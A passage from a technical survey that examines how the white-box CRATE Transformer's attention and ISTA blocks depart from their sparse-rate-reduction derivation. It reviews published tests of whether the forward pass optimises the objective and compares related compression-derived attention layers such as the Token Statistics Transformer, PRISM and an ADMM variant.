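Here the softmax follows from probability theory, as the posterior over subspaces, but it runs over heads, whereas the softmax in attention runs over tokens. Yu and colleagues point out that MSSA with one token, a step size of one and $\gamma = 1$ becomes this denoiser, except for a difference in how the heads are combined. They describe this difference as minor, but it is important because the softmax over a single token is always 1, so the step adds up all the projections. If orthogonal subspaces fill the space, the sum is $x$ itself and nothing has been denoised. The ideal denoiser works by choosing a subspace, which MSSA does not do.

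### The step that the layer takes

The derivation gives $(1-\kappa\gamma)X + \kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(X)$, but the final architecture in both CRATE papers uses $X + \mathrm{MSSA}(X)$, which drops the factor on the skip connection and the step size. The pseudocode in both papers omits them too. In the first paper, it adds the attention output to the unnormalised tokens, and in the longer paper, it adds it to the normalised tokens.

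The table shows the effect of each change on the two-token example from the discussion of the coding rate, where $\gamma = \tfrac12$ and the subspaces are the two coordinate axes. The step size is $\kappa = 1$. The last column gives the rule the layer actually uses, $X + \mathrm{MSSA}(X)$.

| Tokens | $R^c$ at the start | Exact gradient | Truncated series | With softmax | With plain skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
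| $e_1, e_2$ | 0.405 | 0.201 | 0.248 | 0.216 | 0.675 |
| $e_1, e_1$ | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.347 | 0.223 | 0.589 |

For the identical tokens, $\gamma\sigma^2$ is exactly 1, so the truncated gradient vanishes and the tokens don't move. The softmax happens to restore the exact value. For the orthogonal pair, the softmax also causes the leak between groups, moving $e_1$ to about $(0.68, 0.13)$, which has a component on an axis where $e_1$ had none. The plain skip connection raises the rate in both cases.

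The rise follows from the formula before the softmax. Without the shrinking factor, each singular value goes from $\sigma$ to $\sigma(1+\kappa\gamma^2\sigma^2)$, so every direction grows and the rate must go up. But strong directions grow by a larger factor than weak ones. Unless all directions were equally strong, scaling the whole token matrix back to its old size therefore leaves the variation more concentrated and $R^c$ lower than at the start. The layer normalisation after the attention block does something similar, but it rescales each token separately, so this argument does not guarantee a decrease.

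As long as $\kappa\gamma < 1$, the derived step is a multiple of $X + c\,\mathrm{MSSA}(X)$ for some positive constant $c$. The next layer normalisation removes the overall multiple, and a learned output matrix can absorb $c$, so the network loses little when the shrinkage is dropped. Without the shrinkage, however, the attention block alone may not lower the rate, and measuring the rate before the normalisation can give a different result from measuring it afterwards. In the toy example, every figure in the table returns to its starting value once the tokens are scaled back to length one, so the whole reduction came from shortening the tokens.

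CRATE also departs from the derivation in its output matrix. In the derivation, head $k$ multiplies its result by $\gamma U_k$, where $U_k$ is the transpose of the head's input matrix. Yu and colleagues instead train a separate matrix $W$, with $d$ rows and $pK$ columns, and say that this speeds up training considerably. In their tests on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, CRATE-Base classified 70.8% of the images correctly with $W$ and 63.3% with the output matrix from the derivation.

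However, learning $W$ weakens the interpretation. The step pulls a token towards similar tokens within subspace $k$ only if the head's part of $W$ is roughly a positive multiple of $U_k$. Training can instead produce a negative multiple, which pushes similar tokens apart, or a matrix that writes into other subspaces. The code also doesn't keep the columns of $U_k$ orthonormal, since it stores them as an ordinary linear layer.

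### The sparse coding half

The second block should minimise $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_0 - R(X)$, starting from the tokens $X'$ that leave the attention block. The gradient of $R$ contains another matrix inverse, which Yu and colleagues avoid this time without a series. They assume a $d\times d$ dictionary $D$ with orthogonal columns of length one, or nearly so, and look for new tokens $X$ with $X' = DX$ and as few non-zero entries as possible. An orthogonal matrix only rotates the tokens, so $R(DX) = R(X)$ and only the sparsity is left to optimise.

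The equality holds for every $X$ when $D$ is orthogonal, but using it means that no part of the layer acts to increase $R(X)$, the term included in the objective to stop the tokens from collapsing onto one another. The attention block's update omits this term, and the ReLU block's derivation treats it as constant. The constrained problem also has nothing to minimise, because a square, invertible $D$ allows exactly one solution, $X = D^{-1}X'$. The problem must therefore be relaxed before the ReLU block can optimise anything.

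The relaxation is the sparse coding problem that ISTA solves, with an added constraint that the entries may not be negative:

$$\min_{X\ge 0}\; \lambda\lVert X\rVert_1 + \tfrac12\lVert X' - DX\rVert^2.$$

CRATE takes one ISTA step on this problem, with $X'$ itself as the starting guess for $X$:

$$X^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(X' + \eta D^\top(X' - DX') - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big).$$

($\mathbf 1$ is a matrix of ones.) This is an exact proximal gradient step for the relaxed problem, because the proximal operator of the penalty and constraint combined is a ReLU with a shifted threshold. Yu and colleagues chose the relaxed problem, which they describe as simple, reliable and interpretable, but they concede that it has no rigorous justification.

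Taking a single ISTA step is also a choice. If $D$ were orthogonal, the problem would have the closed-form solution $\mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top X' - \lambda\mathbf 1)$, and no iteration would be necessary. CRATE's step goes only part of the way to this solution. For an orthogonal $D$, the expression inside the ReLU is $(1-\eta)X' + \eta D^\top X' - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1$, so with the default $\eta = 0.1$ the old token has weight 0.9 and the rotated token has weight 0.1. This is why the block resembles a residual connection, even though the old token also passes through the ReLU.

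The code initialises $D$ as a random matrix and does nothing to keep it orthogonal. At initialisation, the largest singular value of $D$ is about 2.8 in a large model, so the bound $L$ on how fast the gradient changes is about 8. The default step size of 0.1 is just below the safe limit of $1/L = 0.125$. Yu and colleagues got almost the same ImageNet accuracy with a step size of 0.02 (70.7%) as with the default, but only 66.7% with 0.5. This fits the theory, since 0.5 exceeds even the wider limit of $2/L$, though $D$ changes during training and its later singular values could be quite different.

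The penalty $\lambda$ contributes little to the sparsity. Its default value is 0.1, so the threshold $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01, while the entries of a normalised token are typically around 1 in size. Almost every zero in the output must therefore come from the ReLU setting negative numbers to zero, which enforces the constraint $X \ge 0$. That constraint is not part of sparse rate reduction. Yu and colleagues justify it by theory and experiments from earlier work on classification, and by interpreting each entry as the degree to which the layer selects a dictionary element. Their tests support this account of the sparsity. Changing $\lambda$ to 0.02 or 0.5 moved the accuracy by at most 0.3 points. When they replaced the ReLU with soft thresholding, which follows from the penalty alone, they set $\lambda$ to 10, for a threshold of 1, and accuracy fell to 67.6%.

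An appendix to both papers derives a similar block with a better claim to optimise the original objective. It places a quadratic upper bound on $-R(X)$ and takes one proximal step on the bound. To get a simple formula, Yu and colleagues assume that the incoming tokens have length one and are orthogonal to one another. With $\alpha = d/(n\varepsilon^2)$, the result is

$$X^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\Big(1+\frac{4}{9(1+\alpha)}\Big)D^\top X' - \frac{4\lambda}{9\alpha}\mathbf 1\Big).$$

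In this version, the coding rate does appear in the update, as a factor slightly above one that lengthens the tokens, and the old token does not appear inside the ReLU. The assumption is strong, since orthogonal tokens of fixed length already have the highest possible coding rate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the assumption to hold at initialisation, when the projections are random. This version reached 68.6% on ImageNet, about two points below the default. As with the output matrix, they kept the variant that performed better over the one that followed the derivation more closely.

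### CRATE next to a standard layer

Putting the halves together, and writing $\hat X = \mathrm{LN}(X)$ for the normalised tokens, the layer in the longer paper's pseudocode is

$$X' = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\hat X + W\begin{bmatrix}\mathrm{SSA}_1(\hat X)\\ \vdots\\ \mathrm{SSA}_K(\hat X)\end{bmatrix}\Big), \qquad X^{\text{new}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(X' + \eta D^\top(X' - DX') - \eta\lambda\mathbf 1\big),$$

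with the scores inside each $\mathrm{SSA}_k$ divided by $\sqrt p$. Training sets $U_k$, $W$ and $D$ separately for every layer, along with the gain and offset of each layer normalisation. Separate dictionaries make sense on CRATE's own terms, because the ReLU block expresses the tokens in new coordinates each time. The derivation has no mask to hide later tokens, which text generation requires, but Buchanan and colleagues have since added a derivation of a causal version to their textbook.

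The single matrix per head comes from the exact part of the derivation, and no later step changes it. It makes the attention scores symmetric before the softmax, and among tokens with equally long projections, each token scores highest with itself. A standard head has separate query and key matrices, so neither restriction applies. Most of the other resemblances to a Transformer, including the softmax, the unweighted skip connection, the free output matrix and layer normalisation, come from design choices.

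CRATE is also much smaller than a standard Transformer. With $Kp = d$, the main matrices of a CRATE layer have $3d^2$ weights, compared with $12d^2$ in a standard layer with the usual hidden width of $4d$. This accounts for nearly all of the difference between CRATE-Base, which has 22.8 million parameters, and the standard image Transformer of the same depth and width, which has 86.5 million.

| | CRATE as derived | CRATE as implemented | Standard layer |
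|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | $U_k^\top$ for all three, orthonormal | One learned matrix for all three, unconstrained | Three separate learned matrices |
| Scaling of the scores | None | $1/\sqrt p$ | $1/\sqrt p$ |
| Output matrix | Fixed as $\gamma U_k$ | Learned freely | Learned freely |
| Skip connection around attention | Old tokens times $1-\kappa\gamma$ | Old tokens times 1 | Old tokens times 1 |
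| Second block | One ISTA step with a $d\times d$ dictionary, near-orthogonal | The same, with $D$ unconstrained | Two matrices with a wider hidden layer between them |
| Skip connection around the second block | None; the old token enters inside the ReLU | The same | Yes |
| Layer normalisation | None; tokens assumed to have length one | Before each block | Before each block, in most recent models |
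| Weights in the main matrices | $2d^2$ | $3d^2$ | $12d^2$ |

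## Does CRATE's forward pass optimise its objective?

CRATE's layer departs from exact descent in many places, so algebra alone can't settle whether a trained model lowers the objective. CRATE's designers measured their trained image models and found that tokens became more compressed and sparser with depth, as intended. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024) later tested the attention step on its own in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* and found that it increases the rate, which it was designed to lower.

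### The designers' measurements

Yu and colleagues measured the within-subspace rate $R^c$ after the attention block in every layer of trained CRATE classifiers, using that layer's own subspaces. They also measured the share of nonzero entries after each ReLU block, and averaged both measures over 1,000 ImageNet images.

In CRATE-Small, which has 12 layers, both numbers fell from layer to layer in most cases. Yu and colleagues discuss one exception, the last layer, where the share of non-zero entries rose. They attribute this to the linear classifier that follows, which has to mix sparse features to predict a class. The Tiny, Base and Large models behaved similarly. They also say that models with more layers optimise the two terms better, but the only model with more than 12 layers is CRATE-Large, which is also the widest.

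An untrained CRATE did little to lower the two numbers, and the decrease became much larger as training went on. So the decrease depends on the learned weights as well as the architecture.

These measurements leave out $R(X)$, the term that rewards tokens for spreading out. If $R(X)$ falls as fast as $R^c$, the tokens are only getting shorter or more alike, and the difference between the two rates does not improve. This could be happening, because Yu and colleagues also show heat maps in which tokens look closer to low-rank in deeper layers, which would tend to lower $R(X)$ too.

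The subspaces used to measure $R^c$ also change from layer to layer, so $R^c$ can fall simply because the next layer's matrices $U_k$ have smaller entries or point in directions in which the tokens have smaller components. A ReLU block also separates each attention block from the next, so comparing the outputs of two attention blocks can't isolate the effect of either.

### The attention step on its own

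Hu and colleagues removed these complications. They stacked 12 layers of the update $X + \mathrm{MSSA}(X)$, without ReLU blocks or layer normalisation, and started from 196 random Gaussian tokens of width 384. Each layer had six heads with orthonormal matrices, and the step size and $\gamma$ were both 1. They computed $R^c$ with the same subspaces before and after each layer, and it rose at every layer.

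They trace the rise to the missing shrinkage. CRATE's skip connection keeps the old tokens at full weight, so the first-order term of the truncated gradient disappears and only the second-order term remains.

A single token with a single coordinate $x$ is enough to show the effect. With $\gamma = 1$, its rate is $\tfrac12\ln(1+x^2)$, which grows as $x$ moves away from zero. The table gives the result of one step of size 1 without the softmax.

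| Update | Formula | From $x = 0.5$ | From $x = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | $x - x/(1+x^2)$ | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Series with both terms | $x - x + x^3$ | 0.125 | 8 |
| Series without the first term | $x + x^3$ | 0.625 | 10 |

Starting from $x = 0.5$, the series with both terms nearly matches the exact step, but dropping the first term turns a decrease into an increase. The series with both terms also fails when $x$ starts at 2, because the series diverges when $\gamma x^2 > 1$.

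Both problems appeared in the experiment. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues tested other updates in the same setting. Exact gradient descent lowered the rate across the layers, while the second-order term alone raised it, with or without the softmax. The series with both terms also raised it, so dropping a term can't be the whole cause. Hu and colleagues don't give the variance of their random tokens, but if it was 1, the squared singular values within each subspace ranged from roughly 36 to 484, and the series converges only when they are below 1.

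They did not test the final step of the derivation, $(1-\kappa\gamma)X + \kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(X)$, which includes both the shrinkage and the softmax. The softmax keeps this step bounded, so the failure of the two-term series is only weak evidence that this step would fail too.

The rise may also be less damaging than it looks. At variance 1, a token's score with itself in one head is about 64, while its scores with other tokens mostly lie between −16 and 16, so the softmax gives almost all the weight to the token itself. $\mathrm{MSSA}(X)$ is therefore nearly equal to $X$, and the skip connection roughly doubles every token. Doubling raises the coding rate, but it doesn't change how the tokens are arranged, and a layer normalisation would undo it.

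### Reversing the sign

If the second-order term on its own pushes the rate up, subtracting it should push the rate down. Hu and colleagues built this variant and named it CRATE-N, for negative. In the single-token example it moves 0.5 to 0.375. They compared it with three other versions:

- CRATE-C, for conceptual, uses the output matrix from the derivation, $U = [U_1, \dots, U_K]$.
- CRATE-T, for transpose, uses $U^\top$ in its place. The objective gives no reason to do this, since a head then no longer writes its result back into the subspace it read from.
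- CRATE itself learns a separate output matrix $W$.

All four models had 12 layers, width 384 and six heads. Hu and colleagues trained them from scratch for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with 100 classes.

| Version | Attention output | Parameters | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | added, through $U$ | 3.94M | 76.87 | 43.40 |
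| CRATE-N | subtracted, through $U$ | 3.94M | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-T | added, through $U^\top$ | 3.94M | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | added, through a learned $W$ | 5.71M | 86.67 | 62.40 |

Changing one sign to get CRATE-N raises accuracy by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.7 on CIFAR-100, with no extra parameters. Hu and colleagues take this to suggest that following the objective more faithfully helps. But CRATE-T, which has the same number of parameters and follows the objective less faithfully, beats CRATE-N by another 4.0 and 5.5 points.

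Two controls in Hu and colleagues' appendix further weaken the case for faithfulness. With the identity as output matrix, the model reached 83.18% on CIFAR-10, higher than CRATE-N. With a fixed random matrix, it reached 80.73%, nearly as high as CRATE-N. The derived output matrix did worse than every alternative they tried, including reversing its sign. In their conference slides, they conclude that a more faithful version doesn't necessarily give a better model.

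Layer normalisation, which the trained models applied before every block, also makes it doubtful that CRATE-N is the more faithful version. An exact gradient step shrinks the weak directions most. With CRATE-N's sign and without the softmax, the update instead multiplies each singular value $\sigma$ by $1-\kappa\gamma^2\sigma^2$, which shrinks the strong directions most. The next table shows the effect on tokens with squared singular values of 0.8 and 0.2, for $\gamma = 1$ and a step size of 0.5.

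| Update | $R^c$ after the step | $R^c$ after rescaling to the original size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.385 |
| Exact gradient | 0.207 | 0.376 |
| Second-order term with CRATE-C's sign | 0.580 | 0.375 |
| Second-order term with CRATE-N's sign | 0.202 | 0.401 |

Before rescaling, CRATE-N's sign lowers the rate and CRATE-C's sign raises it. After rescaling, CRATE-C's sign gives the lower rate of the two, and its result is almost the same as the exact gradient's. A trained model may not follow this pattern, because layer normalisation rescales each token separately and the softmax changes the weights. Still, the example makes it hard to treat CRATE-N's higher accuracy as evidence for the objective.

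### The objective as a whole

Hu and colleagues also measured the full objective in all four versions, at each layer and at several points in training. They used sparse rate reduction with its sign flipped, $\lambda\lVert X\rVert_0 + R^c(X\mid U) - R(X)$ with $\lambda = 0.1$, so lower values are better.

Before training, the value fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. During training, the value at each layer rose, with a rare exception in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much and throws away useful information, and that training partly reverses this to improve classification.

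All four versions showed the initial fall, including the two whose attention updates have opposite signs, so the sign of the attention step can't be the cause. Hu and colleagues suspect the ReLU, which is plausible. If the numbers going into a ReLU are random and symmetric around zero, it sets half of them to zero, which lowers the count of non-zero entries, and halves their mean square, which tends to lower the rates.

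The count of nonzero entries probably dominates the objective. A set of 196 tokens of width 384 has 75,264 entries, so setting half of them to zero lowers the objective by about 3,760. For random tokens of variance 1, with $\gamma = 1$, each of the two rates is below 1,000. The formula Hu and colleagues give does not rescale the count. Unless they rescaled it anyway, their curves mostly track sparsity and are weak evidence about compression.

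### How both sets of measurements can be right

Yu and colleagues report that training makes the layers better at lowering the rate and the number of non-zero entries, while Hu and colleagues report that training makes the objective worse. Both findings can be true, because the first compares different layers of one model and the second compares the same layer at different points in training. A measure can rise at every layer during training and still fall from the first layer to the last.

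They also disagree about untrained models. Yu and colleagues saw little optimisation before training, whereas Hu and colleagues saw the objective fall over nine layers. The most likely reason is that they measured different things. Yu and colleagues tracked $R^c$ and sparsity separately on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues added the two, subtracted $R(X)$, and used CIFAR, whose images are much smaller.

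The rise in the attention-only test is also compatible with the designers' falling curves. Suppose an attention block raises the rate from 100 to 110, the ReLU block and the normalisations lower it to 90, and the next attention block raises it to 99. The rate measured after attention then falls from 110 to 99, even though both attention blocks raised it.

A trained CRATE may therefore compress its tokens across its layers through something other than its attention blocks. That would be a problem for the derivation, whose main purpose was to explain attention as compression. Testing this would require measuring $R^c$ immediately before and after each attention block of a trained model, with the same subspaces and the tokens scaled to the same size. Neither group reports this measurement.

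CRATE's designers don't appear to have published a direct reply to Hu and colleagues. In their longer paper, they give a general caveat that they made the simplest choices available and do not claim that the network is optimally designed. They expect that others could refine the approximations.

Some later models give the attention update explicit weights. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024), which applies CRATE to text, describes the update used in practice as weighted. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the shrinkage. Its layer adds up the old tokens, the attention output and a term that ties the tokens to a sparse copy of themselves. The three weights start at the values from the derivation and can change during training, but they must stay non-negative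 and add up to one. The old tokens therefore can't have a weight above one, and the attention output can't change sign. At the Base size, this model came within 0.3 points of CRATE on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 points on CIFAR-100. Restoring the shrinkage thus need not reduce accuracy much, though the model also lacks CRATE's ISTA block, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the shrinkage.

### Whether the objective predicts generalisation

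Even if the forward pass only partly optimises the objective, models with better objective values might still be better models. Hu and colleagues tested this on 64 models, which they trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation until the training loss reached 0.01. The models covered every combination of the four versions of CRATE, two batch sizes, two learning rates, two widths and two dropout settings (dropout randomly switches off units during training). For each model, they averaged the objective over all layers and compared it with the generalisation gap, the validation loss minus the training loss.

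They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of model pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Among the 32 models of width 384, the objective had a $\tau$ of 0.445 with the generalisation gap, the highest of 23 measures. The inverse margin, which is small when a model favours the correct class by a wide margin, came second at 0.415. The objective ranked about 72% of the 496 pairs correctly and the inverse margin about 71%, a difference of about seven pairs.

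At width 768 the objective again had the highest $\tau$ (0.407), ahead of a measure of how flat the loss is around the trained weights (0.337). The inverse margin's $\tau$ dropped to 0.173.

The objective's advantage at width 384 came mostly from comparisons between the four versions of CRATE, where its coefficient was 0.714. When only the batch size changed, the coefficient was −0.067. At width 768, the flatness measure had a higher coefficient than the objective for comparisons between versions (0.573 against 0.375). There are only four versions, and they differ in much more than their value on the objective, so the result does not establish the causal link that Hu and colleagues set out to find.

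The way Hu and colleagues computed the objective adds some uncertainty. Before computing the measures, they removed the layer normalisation that the models had been trained with, so the tokens they evaluated were not the ones that the trained models produce in use.

The correlation is compatible with the finding that the objective gets worse during training, because it covers only models that have reached the same training loss. A small generalisation gap also doesn't guarantee a good model. An untrained network has almost no gap, since it does equally badly on the training and validation images.

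A more direct test is to train on the objective itself. Hu and colleagues added its value at the last layer to the usual classification loss, with a small weight chosen by trying five values. Accuracy rose slightly in all eight comparisons. CRATE-C gained 0.74 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.13 on CIFAR-100, while CRATE gained 0.12 on each. They report one figure per model and no error bars, so the gains for CRATE could be chance variation between training runs.

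The choice of layer affected accuracy about as much as the penalty itself. On CIFAR-10, applying the penalty at layer 2 raised CRATE's accuracy by 0.36 points, three times the gain from applying it at the last layer. Applying it at layer 6 raised accuracy for CRATE-C and CRATE but lowered it by 0.69 points for CRATE-N. When Hu and colleagues applied the penalty to a randomly chosen layer during training, all four versions lost between 1.2 and 1.9 points.

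## Other algorithms for compression give other forms of attention

CRATE's attention comes from one way of approximating one gradient. Other researchers have kept the aim of compressing tokens towards subspaces but changed the objective, the approximation or the optimisation algorithm. The resulting layers differ a lot. One computes no scores between pairs of tokens, and two have no feed-forward block.

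### Attention from averages: the Token Statistics Transformer

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Token Statistics Transformer*, start from the older form of rate reduction, in which each token belongs to a group. Membership can be partial: $\pi_{jk}$ is the share of token $j$ that belongs to group $k$, and a token's shares add up to one. With $n_k = \sum_j \pi_{jk}$ and $c = d/\varepsilon^2$, the rate within groups is

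$$R_c = \frac12\sum_{k=1}^K \frac{n_k}{n}\log\det(I + cM_k), \qquad M_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_j \pi_{jk}\,x_jx_j^\top.$$

The key step replaces the log-determinant by an upper bound. For any orthogonal matrix $U$,

$$\log\det(I + cM) \le \sum_i \log\big(1 + c\,(U^\top M U)_{ii}\big).$$

Each diagonal entry on the right is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $M$. The logarithm is concave, so the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The two sides are equal when the columns of $U$ are eigenvectors of $M$.

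The diagonal entry for column $i$ of $U_k$ is the average squared coordinate of the group's tokens along that column, $m_{ki}$. A gradient step on the bound needs only these averages:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j - \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{k=1}^K \pi_{jk}\,U_kD_kU_k^\top x_j, \qquad D_k = \mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{c}{1+c\,m_{k1}},\dots,\frac{c}{1+c\,m_{kp}}\Big).$$

The layer never compares two tokens, and other tokens affect $x_j$ only through the averages. Like an exact gradient step on $R^c$, the layer mainly shrinks the directions in which a group varies little. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of tokens, rather than quadratically.

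Wu and colleagues still use a softmax to compute the memberships $\pi_{jk}$. They divide $\lVert U_k^\top x_j\rVert^2$ by a learned temperature and take the softmax over the heads. This is the posterior over subspaces that the first CRATE paper derived from Bayes' rule, so the softmax has a probabilistic justification under the same assumptions.

Wu and colleagues prove the bound and show that it still holds for the smaller $d\times p$ matrices if each group's tokens lie entirely within its subspace. However, a learned $U_k$ is the same for every input and can't contain the eigenvectors for all of them, so the bound is normally loose in practice. The step also omits part of the gradient. Zhou and Yang (2026), in *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*, point out that the derivation holds the memberships fixed, although they depend on the tokens. They also note that square orthogonal matrices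 always meet the subspace condition but give every head a projection of the same length, which makes all memberships equal.

The bound also discards information about how coordinates vary together. Suppose a single head covers the whole plane, and compare the tokens $e_1, e_2$ with two copies of $(0.71, 0.71)$. Both pairs have the same average squared coordinate on each axis, so the layer shrinks them by the same factor, although their coding rates are 0.693 and 0.549. Zhou and Yang recover part of this information by dividing the coordinates into small groups and keeping the products of coordinates within each group. They prove that merging groups never loosens the bound. Groups of one coordinate give the original layer, and a single group of all $p$ coordinates gives the gradient of the full log-determinant. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling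 via MCR2 Objective* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) derives another layer from the same bound by learning the memberships separately from the subspaces.

The trained versions of the Token Statistics Transformer depart from the derivation in familiar ways. They don't keep the matrices orthogonal, they learn a separate output matrix, and they take the feed-forward block from existing architectures. Wu and colleagues measured the bound in a trained image model on 500 training and 500 validation images, and found that it mostly decreases from layer to layer. As with CRATE, they computed the bound at each layer using that layer's own matrices, so part of the decrease could come from the change of matrices.

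### Denoising without a feed-forward block

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, start from a model of noisy tokens instead of a coding rate. A token $i$ of group $k$ has the form

$$x_i = U_ka_i + \sum_{j\neq k}U_je_{ij},$$

where the entries of the signal $a_i$ are Gaussian with variance 1 and those of the noise $e_{ij}$ are Gaussian with variance $\delta^2$. All the noise therefore lies in the subspaces of other groups. The layer that should remove it is

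$$X \leftarrow X + \eta\sum_{k=1}^K U_kU_k^\top X\,\varphi\big(X^\top U_kU_k^\top X\big),$$

where $\varphi$ turns each column of scores into weights. If $\varphi$ is a softmax, this is CRATE's attention step with the output matrix from the derivation. The problem contains no sparsity term, so nothing in it calls for a second block.

Wang and colleagues prove how much this layer improves a group's signal-to-noise ratio, which they define as the size of its tokens' components inside the group's subspace divided by the size of their components outside it. Their theorem assumes that the subspaces are known and mutually orthogonal, that the groups are equally large, that $p$ is at least of order $\log n$, and that $\delta$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/p}$. It also assumes a special $\varphi$ that, after the softmax, sets every weight above a threshold $\theta > 1/2$ to $\theta$ and every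 other weight to zero. When there are enough tokens, each layer multiplies the ratio by exactly $1+\eta\theta$, with high probability. For example, a step size $\eta$ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.8 improve the ratio by 40% per layer. Wang and colleagues call this a linear rate, which in optimisation means a constant factor per step.

Because of the threshold, the theorem covers only a case in which no information passes between tokens. Softmax weights add up to one, so at most one of them can exceed ½. In the head of its own group, a token's score with itself is about $p$, far above its scores with other tokens, so only its weight on itself survives. In the other heads, where the token has only noise, no weight survives. Attention therefore works as a switch that detects the token's subspace, and the layer adds $\eta\theta\,U_kU_k^\top x_i$ to the token, which lengthens the signal and leaves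 the noise unchanged.

The theorem helps to interpret the rise in $R^c$ that Hu and colleagues found in CRATE's attention step. In the theorem's setting, too, the tokens get longer and their coding rate rises, but their signal-to-noise ratio improves.

In their experiments on real data, Wang and colleagues use a plain softmax and learn different subspaces in every layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to the trained models. They conclude that feed-forward blocks improve performance only marginally. Their image results make this doubtful, since the attention-only model was almost eight points less accurate on ImageNet than a CRATE model with nearly twice as many parameters.

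### Signal minus noise: PRISM

Huang (2026), in *PRISM*, divides the subspaces into two sets, $U_{s,k}$ for signal and $U_{n,k}$ for noise. The objective to maximise is the coding rate in the signal subspaces minus $\omega$ times the coding rate in the noise subspaces. Following CRATE, Huang replaces each gradient by softmax attention, which gives

$$X \leftarrow X + \eta\big(A_s(X) - \omega A_n(X)\big), \qquad A_s(X) = \sum_k U_{s,k}U_{s,k}^\top X\,\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{X^\top U_{s,k}U_{s,k}^\top X}{\sqrt p}\Big),$$

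with $A_n$ defined in the same way. One set of heads adds its output to the tokens and the other set subtracts it.

These signs don't follow from the objective. The exact gradient of a coding rate is the part of each token that can't be predicted from all the tokens together. Raising the signal's rate therefore means moving a token away from similar tokens, whereas $A_s$ moves it towards their average. CRATE approximates the gradient as $\nabla R^c \approx \gamma(X - \mathrm{MSSA}(X))$, so attention should enter with a minus sign for the signal and a plus sign for the noise. Huang instead replaces the whole inverse matrix in the gradient with a softmax, which reverses the signs because it adds similar tokens where the inverse subtracts them. The two agree in direction only where a token attends almost entirely to itself.

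The objective also doesn't specify which subspaces hold the signal. In text, Huang identifies signal with long-range meaning and noise with local syntax, and builds this difference into the position information. PRISM uses rotary embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates by angles proportional to a token's position, so that attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Increasing a number called the base, usually 10,000, makes the slower pairs rotate even more slowly. PRISM uses a base of $10{,}000\pi$ for the signal heads and $10{,}000/\pi$ for the noise heads, which gives the signal heads a longer range.

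Huang includes the factor $\pi$ because of a conjecture that frequencies with an irrational ratio stop the two sets of heads from interfering over long sequences. Huang supports the conjecture by analogy with the mechanics of stable orbits but does not prove it. In the usual form of rotary embeddings, the fastest pair rotates by one radian per token whatever the base, so the two sets still share at least one frequency.

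In a small model trained on simple children's stories, a signal head linked "door" to an earlier "key", while a noise head linked "door" to the nearby word "for". These are selected examples, and the designer had already given the two sets of heads different ranges. Huang acknowledges that the effect of longer wavelengths still has to be separated from that of irrational ratios. The derivation covers only the attention block, and the feed-forward block is left for future work.

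### Splitting the problem with ADMM

Bai and colleagues keep all three terms of sparse rate reduction but divide them between training and the forward pass. The term $R(X)$ moves into the training loss. The forward pass handles the other two with ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers. ADMM gives each term its own copy of the variable and pushes the copies to agree:

$$\min_{X,S}\; R^c(X\mid U) + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to } X = S.$$

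A third matrix $P$ accumulates the disagreement between the copies. With $\rho$ as the penalty for disagreement, one layer is one round of updates:

$$\begin{aligned}
X^{\text{new}} &= (1-\kappa\gamma-\kappa\rho)X + \kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(X) + \kappa\rho(S-P),\\
S^{\text{new}} &= \mathrm{ReLU}\big(X^{\text{new}} + P - \tfrac{\lambda}{\rho}\mathbf 1\big),\\
P^{\text{new}} &= P + X^{\text{new}} - S^{\text{new}}.
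\end{aligned}$$

The first line is a single gradient step with CRATE's approximation of $\nabla R^c$. The second is an exact solution once Bai and colleagues add CRATE's constraint that the entries be non-negative. The second step needs no dictionary because the penalty applies directly to a copy of the tokens. CRATE's ISTA block becomes a ReLU with no weight matrix, but each layer must pass on three matrices instead of one.

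The training loss comes from LeJEPA, a self-supervised method. The loss is low when a network gives different crops of an image similar embeddings, and when the embeddings of many images are distributed like draws from a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. Bai and colleagues prove that the covariance part of this loss has the same optimum as the coding rate, for centred embeddings with a fixed total variance. Near the optimum, both penalise deviations in proportion to the squared distance between the covariance and the identity.

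However, the theorem compares two functions of the same covariance matrix, while the design applies them to different data. $R(X)$ measures the spread of the tokens within one input, and the loss measures the spread of embeddings across a batch of images. The embeddings of different images could spread out while the tokens within each image become nearly identical. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two covariance matrices may differ and claim only a similar effect on the learned representation.

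The standard convergence results for ADMM don't apply to these layers because they assume convex terms and accurately solved subproblems. Here, $R^c$ is not convex, the first line takes one approximate step, and the subspaces change in every layer. The choice of algorithm still seems to matter in practice. With the same training and almost the same number of parameters, this design was 3.9 to 6.6 points more accurate than the attention-only model of Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

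### One objective, with and without pairwise scores

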